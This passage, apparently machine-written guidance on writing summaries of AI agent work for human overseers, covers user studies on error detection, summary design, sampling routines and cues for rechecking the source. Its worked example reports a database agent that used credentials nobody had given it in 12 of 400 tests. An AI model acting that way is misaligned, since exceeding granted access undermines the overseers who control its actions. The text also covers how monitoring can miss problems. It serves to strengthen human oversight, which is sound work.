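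A list of requirements seems to help people find errors more than an account of what the agent did. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 employees of a technology company three kinds of summary of an agent's finished work. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants noticed 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a paragraph of cited text, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each kind of summary came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process had looked reasonable, which is a good argument for building a summary around a frame specification instead of an account of the agent's steps.

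The same researchers then combined requirements, assumptions and linked evidence in one display and tested it against the agent's ordinary record, with 12 new participants. People who caught an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary record. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% without it, a difference that means little with so few people. Those who wrongly accepted an answer were more confident with the new display (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6). The green ticks beside completed requirements may have contributed. A page for overseers should therefore mark missing fields and leave the others unmarked.

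The largest of these studies is also the closest to AI oversight. Shi and colleagues collected judgements from 416 raters on tasks that included spotting unsafe plans by AI agents and deception by AI models, and combined the answers of three raters on each item. On items that the AI model got wrong, these groups were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% of the time with the candidate answers. A similar fall, from 36.2% to 21.8%, followed a second kind of help, in which another model split the task into parts and usually filled them in. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because the groups did better on items the models got right.

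On one set of tasks, raters without help recognised 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% for raters given candidate answers and 84.9% for raters given the task split into parts. The researchers treat these comparisons as observational, so they don't prove that the help caused the difference. Still, human overseers are most useful when they catch what the AI misses, and the raters with help did worse at this. A company can protect against this problem by having some overseers read the source and record a verdict before they see any summary.

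### The database summary, rewritten

The original summary of the database agent's tests read:

> The agent stayed within its permissions in 97% of tests, up from 95%; reviewers suggested follow-up on some cases.

A version that follows the advice above could read:

> Should the company give the agent write access to its production database? In 12 of 400 tests (3%), the agent used credentials that nobody had given it. In the other 388 (97%), it stayed within its permissions. The company's limit for breaches is 1%, or 4 tests in 400. The reviewer wrote that "access should wait until somebody has explained the 12 cases". The cause is still unknown. In 20 of 400 tests (5%), the previous agent also used credentials that nobody had given it. The difference could easily be due to chance. The logs of all 12 breaches are attached, along with 20 logs that a program drew at random from the other 388.

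The figures would link to the test results, and the quotation to the reviewer's note. The summariser makes no recommendation, although most readers will see that the evidence favours waiting. The overseer can see that the only recommendation on the page comes from the reviewer.

This version is about 110 words, nearly six times as long as the original. A version for an overseer in a hurry could omit the paragraph on the previous agent with little harm, because the company isn't choosing between the two agents. It would still have to include the limit and the reviewer's condition.

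### Release and regular sampling

Before a company relies on a summariser, it should check a random sample of its summaries against their sources. A workable routine has four steps:

1. Write a frame specification for each kind of decision, and record which model, instructions and template the company is testing.
2. Draw 60 summaries at random. Someone with the source checks each field, starting with whether the summary still answers the oversight question.
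3. If any summary has replaced the question, fix the cause and draw a fresh sample. The old sample can show only that the summariser now handles those 60 sources.
4. For decisions that are hard to reverse, check 300 summaries and measure the verdict shift as well.

If the company finds no replaced question in a random sample of 60 summaries, it can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 5%. At a rate of 5%, a sample of that size would contain none about 4.6% of the time (0.95 to the power 60). With 300 clean summaries, the bound falls to about 1%. For any clean sample, the bound is roughly three divided by the sample size. A single replaced question among 60 summaries raises the bound to 7.7%.

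A rate of 5% could still do a lot of damage. A company that produces 1,000 summaries a month would have 50 that answer the wrong question. But checking 300 summaries at half an hour each takes 150 hours, so few companies will want to do it for routine decisions.

The bound also assumes that the checker notices every replaced question. If checkers miss one in five, 60 apparently clean summaries are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. The bound applies only to the mixture of summaries in the sample. If only three of the 60 concern database access, they are consistent with a failure rate of up to 63% for such decisions. The company should therefore sample each important kind of decision separately.

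After release, a smaller regular sample can detect deterioration. If the company checks 20 summaries a week and the rate of replaced questions rises to 10%, the first week's sample has an 88% chance of including at least one. At 5%, the chance is 64%. The sample should include summaries that led to approval as well as those that led to refusal, because people have little reason to reopen an approval that hasn't yet caused trouble. A new model, template or set of instructions can change how summaries are written, so the company should repeat the release check after any such change.

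### When to return to the source

Some signs should send an overseer to the source before reaching a verdict:

- The summary leaves a required field empty or marks it "not stated in the source".
- A quotation doesn't match the source, or a linked passage doesn't support the sentence that cites it.
- Two independent summaries disagree about a field.
- The result is close to the threshold, where wording is most likely to tip the verdict.
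- The agent under review wrote the summary, or an important claim rests only on the agent's own report.
- A wrong decision would be hard to reverse.

An overseer who doubts a summary has good reason to open the source, but feeling confident is a poor reason not to. Participants in two of the experiments above became more confident in answers that were wrong. The company should also pick some cases at random in which the overseer has to read the source, because something can be wrong even when nothing looks odd. For example, when Anthropic's agents stopped looking for new techniques, their scores stayed normal for three days.

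Before opening the source, the overseer should write down a provisional verdict and what evidence would change it, then look for that evidence first. Someone inclined to approve the database agent might write "any breach that could happen again in production" and start with the 12 logs. Someone inclined to refuse might write "proof that a fault in the tests caused all 12". If the overseer can't think of anything that would change the verdict, a colleague who hasn't seen the summary should read the source instead.
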